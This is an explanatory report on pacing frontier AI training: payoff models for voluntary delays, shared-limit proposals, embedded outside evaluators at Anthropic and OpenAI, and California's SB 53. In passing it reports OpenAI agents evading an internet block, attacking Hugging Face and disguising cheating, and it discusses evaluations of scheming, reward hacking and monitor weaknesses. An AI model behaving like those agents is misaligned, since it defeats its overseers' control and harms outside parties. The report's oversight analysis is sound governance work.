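If B delays, A gets 5 by carrying on and 3 by delaying. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on and −2 by delaying. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both carry on and get 0, although each would get 3 if both delayed.

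An agreement to delay solves the problem only if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose each promises to delay but will resume training if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats unnoticed gets 5. If its rival notices at once and resumes too, both get 0. If the chance of being noticed is p, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the promise when p is above 40%. Inspection can therefore be far from perfect, but it has to be quick, because a company that cheats for two months before anyone notices has already gained most of the advantage.

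The game also has to account for OpenAI and Anthropic pausing without an agreement. After an accident, a company has its own reason to stop, because another breach could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. If avoiding those losses adds more than 2 points to its payoff from delaying, the company should delay whatever its rival does. This fits OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause, but it fits Anthropic's November delay less well because that delay was not a response to an accident.

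Amodei offers another reason, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced their choice, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, if a reputation for caution cut the loss of customers from 3 points to less than 1, delaying would be the better choice even against a rival that carried on. Nolan reports that the two companies behave somewhat like this, competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave. Reputation does less to support a delay that is long or expensive, and it does little to restrain a company whose customers don't care about safety.

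### Proposals for shared limits

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if that became necessary. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a fuller case in September. He had come to think that spending more on safety was not enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.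 Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others.

His November essay added an outline for legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes its central limit as "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small voluntary version of another part of the plan. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

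Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes that companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only by showing that its safeguards were sufficient for the next stage. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

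In practice, a company would measure its model's perplexity during training. When the model reached the agreed level, the company would have to show that its monitors still worked before making a more capable model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that judging whether a model has reached that level is separate from judging whether the monitors work. Reviewers can use perplexity to decide when to check a model, but they still need a test of whether people can monitor it.

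Perplexity alone is a doubtful trigger for a review, because a rule based on it would have treated GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 alike. OpenAI proposes using perplexity together with other tests, which would help if those tests could also trigger a review. Companies would also have to agree on a common sample of text to measure perplexity on.

Monitoring is a better choice for the first safety test because many other safeguards depend on someone noticing when a model misbehaves. Both UK AISI and former OpenAI researchers have warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a strict test might block models that companies are already training. A lenient test might only require a company to show that it has monitoring software.

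Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Where the limit is set matters a lot. If companies set it at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company with a model at 0.76 would reach it in under five months at the rate OpenAI's figure has fallen since February. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years. Companies could sign the same agreement with very different expectations of when it would affect them.

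Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body decides when a limit rises, since speed limits and drug approvals also change with evidence. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it has not proposed how. Amodei gives governments a clearer role, though someone would still have to set his thresholds and decide how much safety a given ability requires.

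### Objections and replies

Many critics worry that foreign rivals will carry on training. If a rule binds only American companies, a Chinese developer can act as B does in the payoff table and collect the 5 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a good answer for short delays, because a six-week delay uses up little of a lead measured in months. Repeated delays would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too, so Amodei's plan for coordination with China would then become essential.

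Checking that a company has really paused is also difficult. OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt only after it had ended, and Anthropic did much the same with its summer pause, so rivals had no chance to verify either pause or respond with their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions by each company. Watching data centres from outside would not be enough, because a company that postponed pre-training could use the same chips for RL, and an observer who measured only electricity use might see no change. Inspectors would need access to the company's records to know what each large job was doing.

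Progress may also speed up after a delay, because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and the company may receive more hardware. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of improvements would give the same chips about 23% more effective compute. Anthropic's January run could therefore produce a stronger model than the November run would have. gw attributes OpenAI's recent fall in perplexity to the company applying two years of research at once, which would be the same effect on a larger scale.

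Such a jump is dangerous if safety staff have prepared only for the weaker model. It also means that a pause gains less time than it lasts. But Anthropic moved some of the researchers who would have found those better methods, which should reduce the effect. A shared rule could reduce it further by requiring a safety review at each threshold, however quickly a model reached it. The weeks gained are still valuable if staff use them to build security that will also protect the stronger model. OpenAI's experience shows that a company can spend a pause on security and still miss a gap, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much it improved safety.

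Other critics suspect the motives of the companies asking for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and objects to letting it set the pace. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the companies already ahead. The AI Daily Brief lists similar complaints about the July letter, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman on the same grounds.

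The payoff table answers part of this criticism by showing that a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing it alone, just as a factory owner can support a pollution law without wanting to be the only one who pays for filters. Anthropic has also accepted some of that loss by delaying its own model, though this was easier for it than it would be for most companies because it had raised $81 billion in its stock market flotation less than two weeks before the announcement. None of this shows that the leading companies would choose good limits for everyone else, which is a reason to have someone without a stake in the result write and enforce them.

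Mowshowitz worries, by contrast, that the companies are doing far too little. He thinks Amodei assumes, with little argument, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. In his view, Anthropic's example draws other companies into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad bargain if the industry's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says the Race to the Top works better when Anthropic leads. Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, it also works when Anthropic is in second place.

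Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Six weeks of work by a hundred specialists could make a real difference if the necessary safeguards are known but unfinished. It would only postpone the danger if nobody knows what those safeguards are. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but under a voluntary system Anthropic would also make that judgment itself.

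## Outside evaluators in development decisions

OpenAI decided for itself in August that its safeguards were ready for its largest RL run. Anthropic's leaders will make a similar judgement in January, when they decide whether to start pre-training. A company can involve outsiders in such decisions to different degrees. It can tell them that it is planning a run, let them test its models, or let them judge its safety argument and publish the verdict. It could also let them block the run, but none of the arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 allows this.

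| Role | Access it needs | Who had it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of a planned run | The plan, including dates, computing power, expected abilities and security | Trusted bodies such as governments, where companies kept their Seoul promise to share such details "as appropriate" |
| Testing models | Models or checkpoints to run, ideally with their raw reasoning and without refusals | Several groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce |
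| Judging the safety argument in public | The argument and its evidence, training records, staff who can explain them, and a right to publish | METR at Anthropic, with redactions. OpenAI's assessors began similar work in November |
| Blocking a run | All of this before the decision, and authority that the company cannot override | No outside evaluator |

An outside group can have one role without the others. A government might know about every training run but have no access to the models, and a tester might spend weeks on a checkpoint without learning why the company thinks it is safe to continue training.

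### Telling outsiders about a run

A company can easily give advance notice of a frontier training run because it already has the information. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out that the company knows when, where and how it will train, and should have a forecast of the model's abilities. Writing this down adds little to the cost of the run.

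With advance notice of a training run, a government's cyber agency can help protect the cluster from spies, and testers can keep staff free for the weeks after training ends. Belfield thinks such notice might speed up evaluation, which would partly answer the worry that outside scrutiny causes delays.

A government could also check a company's figures against one another, because the length of a run, its computing power, its data and the expected abilities should be roughly in proportion. Suppose a company reports that it will use 100,000 chips for 60 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the chips would do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had reported 5 × 10²⁵, officials would have reason to ask what it planned to do with the chips for the other three-quarters of the time.

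Belfield would keep some details from the public. A company could announce whether it thinks its security meets its commitments, but tell only its home government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how. Deciding whether to publish dates, computing power and data is harder, because rivals could use them to work out when a product is due and what it costs. Belfield would weigh that commercial harm against the benefit to schools, job centres and others who need time to prepare. Keeping a cluster's location secret will probably matter less as clusters grow, since anyone with satellite images can find a very large one. Competition law shouldn't be an obstacle if companies publish the information or give it to governments, but it might be if they share it privately with a few rivals.

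Belfield's list suits a large pre-training run best. For an RL run, outsiders would also want to know which tools the agents can use and which other systems they can reach, since those details mattered most in OpenAI's incidents. In either case, they would be relying on the company's own description, and checking its accuracy requires inside access.

### The case for looking inside

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints before release. For GPT-5, outside groups examined abilities such as working autonomously for long periods, deceiving people and attacking software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release miss too much. It cites harm that can occur before such tests, models recognising that they are being tested, and the developer's procedures, such as whether its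 monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts.

Apollo Research therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal models, records and staff. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, for example, a test of a finished model could not have revealed the agents' messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, but an outsider who could read the company's internal discussions might have asked why nobody had stopped the work.

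A company's own safety staff could do the same job and know its systems better, but their employer falls behind competitors whenever it delays. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outside reader can find serious weaknesses in an argument that a company has already accepted. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought this gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. Commercial pressure may have had nothing to do with these faults.

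Outsiders who examine several companies can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of new releases. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

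Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent evaluation methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman added that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. That is another reason to test models in the settings where the company's staff use them.

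### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

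METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained.

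Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and don't have a bank examiner's legal powers.

Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is hard to reconcile with that standard. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will embed evaluators from Accenture while paying the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty, the London company leading the evaluation work, has belonged to Accenture since January.

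Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal. It wrote that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. By 15 December it aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

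### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the October announcement. Until 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try unreleased models.

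The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because the company disclosed their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them.

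The internal models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| What METR looked at | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
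| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |

The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better shows what the index alone can establish. METR's conclusion of "about twice" rests partly on non-public evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

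METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had been more important a year earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

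Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how that could be consistent with a doubling overall. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

The argument starts from the idea that models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributed half the old rate of progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much work. New ideas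 also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much work. That is close to the employees' figure, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's estimate is very uncertain and the polls counted emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's own rules. The version of its policy in force since July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. A company reaches it when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated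 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but because METR had seen the private report, it could suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

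Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. There is a safety reason for such redactions, since a published account of how to speed up AI research could make every company faster. But Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

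Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The set categories it described in October are narrower, so later reports may contain more evidence, although a category such as model design could still cover a lot of information.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Despite these limits, the work produced new information. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

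### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI, including desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access. 杨 reports in *OpenAI新举措* that Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said that because risks were rising, training and evaluation now mattered as well as deployment.

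OpenAI published its priorities for this work on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that one priority is an independent review of its safety cases. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether teams followed the conditions they had set for themselves, and whether training rewards deception. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

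In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to get around their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, and some researchers |
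| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce, six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
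| Goodfire | Whether a model's internal workings can reveal problems during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. In an earlier three-week exercise inside the company, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

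Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the non-profit's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

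Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This severely limits an assessment meant to look earlier in development, because outsiders have no other way to test those models. The full findings will go to at least one body that oversees the company, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

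Apollo Research's terms differ somewhat. It will publish two reports, one on what is rewarded in training and one on tests, internal use and detection. According to its account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can describe how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

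Apollo Research can use what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team restarted a run before repairing a known leak. Apollo Research could publish this if it found the restart in the records. If it did not, and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, it could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of information least likely to be written down.

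Goodfire's role is less like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

### How the pilot compares with the promise

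Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and on the company's devices, so OpenAI is keeping the part of Altman's promise about desks and laptops. The evaluators have a right to publish, but it doesn't cover internal models. The largest gap is in what the evaluators can see and whom they can talk to.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the work's narrow scope. Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Von Arx is mainly concerned about limited access to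 employees because they tell evaluators what to look for. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

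The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a limited trial, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. That lack doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to be told when an employee contacts an evaluator, since Anthropic encourages such contact. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. But he concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's September promise.

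### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to employees are especially sensitive because OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The three deny misconduct and want clear rules on such contacts. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) writes on behalf of people who help AI whistleblowers and cites the dismissals as evidence that companies should not be left to supervise themselves.

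It is unclear from these accounts what the researchers shared or whether a clear rule forbade it. A company must be able to punish leaks if it is to admit evaluators safely. But OpenAI had invited METR in to study the Hugging Face attack, and the two were discussing further work in September. Employees whose job includes talking to evaluators need to know which conversations could end their careers.

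OpenAI's November terms make this clearer, but mainly by restricting contact. An employee who is not on Apollo Research's approved list must expect OpenAI to find out if they report a problem. After the dismissals, some will probably say nothing. The evaluators could not know how much they had missed, so this restriction could do more damage than a redaction, which Apollo Research can at least point out to readers.

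### Objections to outside involvement

Every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks, as the contractor's part in the Claude Mythos Preview case showed. Testing outside the company is also risky. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners, partly because of how the partners had set up the tests. Embedding evaluators reduces both risks because they work in the company's secure environment and no copy of the model has to leave it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping outsiders on site, if the company's own security is good.

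Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Solaiman stresses that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and METR is now working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Assessing five companies this way four times a year would take about 550 person-weeks, or only about twelve people working full-time. However, that would cover a single question, and AI companies often want to hire the people who could do the work, as METR's disclosure about the job offer suggests.

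The objection that outside evaluators would delay development is stronger for some roles than for others. Giving them notice of a training run takes a few days of paperwork, and they can study training records while the run continues. But a review that must finish before training starts could leave thousands of chips idle. With advance notice and access to earlier models, evaluators could do much of that review beforehand, as companies can with their own safety cases.

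Outside involvement can also make it unclear who is responsible. If evaluators approve a run that later causes harm, the company may point to their approval, and they may reply that they saw only what the company showed them. Evaluators may also have worked with the company before. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on testing its training against scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. That experience is useful, but it may make Apollo slower to find fault with methods it already knows. A clear written scope helps, as does a rule that the company remains accountable for its decision whatever the evaluators conclude.

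Outside evaluators' dependence on the company is the hardest problem to solve. METR and Transluce remove one source of pressure by refusing payment, but they still need the company's permission to do the work. A company may not invite back an evaluator that is too critical, and it can choose the most agreeable one available. Evaluators' right to report refused requests and unjustified redactions gives the public some protection, but refusing a request does the company little harm if its competitors' evaluators face the same limits.

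### Why nobody outside can block a run

Under OpenAI's pilot, Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so an alarming finding could reach people with the power to stop a run. But those people would be deciding on behalf of OpenAI, and they don't have to act on what Transluce tells them.

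Current assessments also arrive too late to influence most of the decisions they examine, though their findings can improve the next decision. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 113 days after 15 July. At the rate METR measured in November, the time horizons of the best models roughly double in that time. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI will run until about mid-March.

An evaluator with a veto over a training run would need to see the plan and the evidence beforehand, and it would need a standard for deciding when to refuse. Without a standard, a few people at a private non-profit could stop a project worth billions on their own judgement, with no public mandate and no way for the company to appeal. Few companies would volunteer for that, and those that did would have good reason to pick a lenient evaluator.

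A veto could also make the evaluator's other work harder, because an engineer may be less open about a weakness with someone who could halt the run that afternoon than with someone who will write a report in three months. Bank examiners face the same reluctance, but the law requires banks to answer their questions and open their records.

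## What governments require before release

AI companies have far fewer legal duties to open their records than banks do. No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The main laws require companies to write down how they manage risk, follow what they have written and report some of the results. The table covers three laws and two voluntary arrangements.

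| Instrument | When duties begin | What the company does | Who receives the result | If it fails to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | When it starts training a model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations | Publishes and follows a safety framework, and reports serious incidents and the risks of internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
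| EU AI Act (in force) | At most two weeks after it knows that a model will reach 10²⁵ operations | Notifies the European Commission, then assesses and reduces serious risks | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict sales |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | When the law takes effect | Publishes a safety framework and reports incidents within 72 hours | A new state office | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
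| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release | Gives the government access to the model | Federal agencies | No penalty in the order |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | During training | Sets up internal controls and has an outsider check them | A committee of the company's own board | No legal penalty |

### California's SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers much more than release. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations, although most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. "Catastrophic risk" includes risk from developing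 or storing a model as well as from deploying it.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it reviews a model's risks before releasing it or using it "extensively internally", and what it does about models that might get around oversight inside the company. This is formally a development-stage framework, but the state sets no standard for what the descriptions must contain, so a company can satisfy much of the law by clearly describing a weak rule.

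A company can be liable for breaking a framework it has published, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties but also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI left its instruction to halt development of Critical models out of the document it wrote to meet California's requirements, so the state might find that promise hard to enforce. A company also has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could drop a condition on a training run on 1 March, start the run on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March.

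The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 1% of the cost of a model that takes hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The schedule is also slow. OpenAI's agents first tried to get around the internet block nine weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and both events could fall between two quarterly summaries.

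Companies have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company could lose the weights of its most dangerous model and have no duty under this rule to tell the state until someone was hurt. A model's deception counts if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to disguise their cheating, and their test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The state could therefore argue that this category applied, but it would still have to prove the link to catastrophic risk.

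The definition of catastrophe also leaves gaps. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used a stolen model to cause five of the $300 million blackouts in the earlier example, the damage would total $1.5 billion, but each blackout would be a separate incident below the damage threshold. The criminals might also be directing the model closely enough to count as human oversight.

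SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of sharing information with METR.

The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that officials have no systematic way to check whether companies comply with SB 53, and that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable. It says that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed, and it treats SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems. The law lets companies design their own safeguards but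 requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The Carnegie report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and there is little public evidence yet of how well the law works. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual incident report is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in how the law is judged, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a frontier model by training compute alone, and according to Kaplan's disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic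 is still covered if any of its models passed that threshold. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January whether to change the definition.

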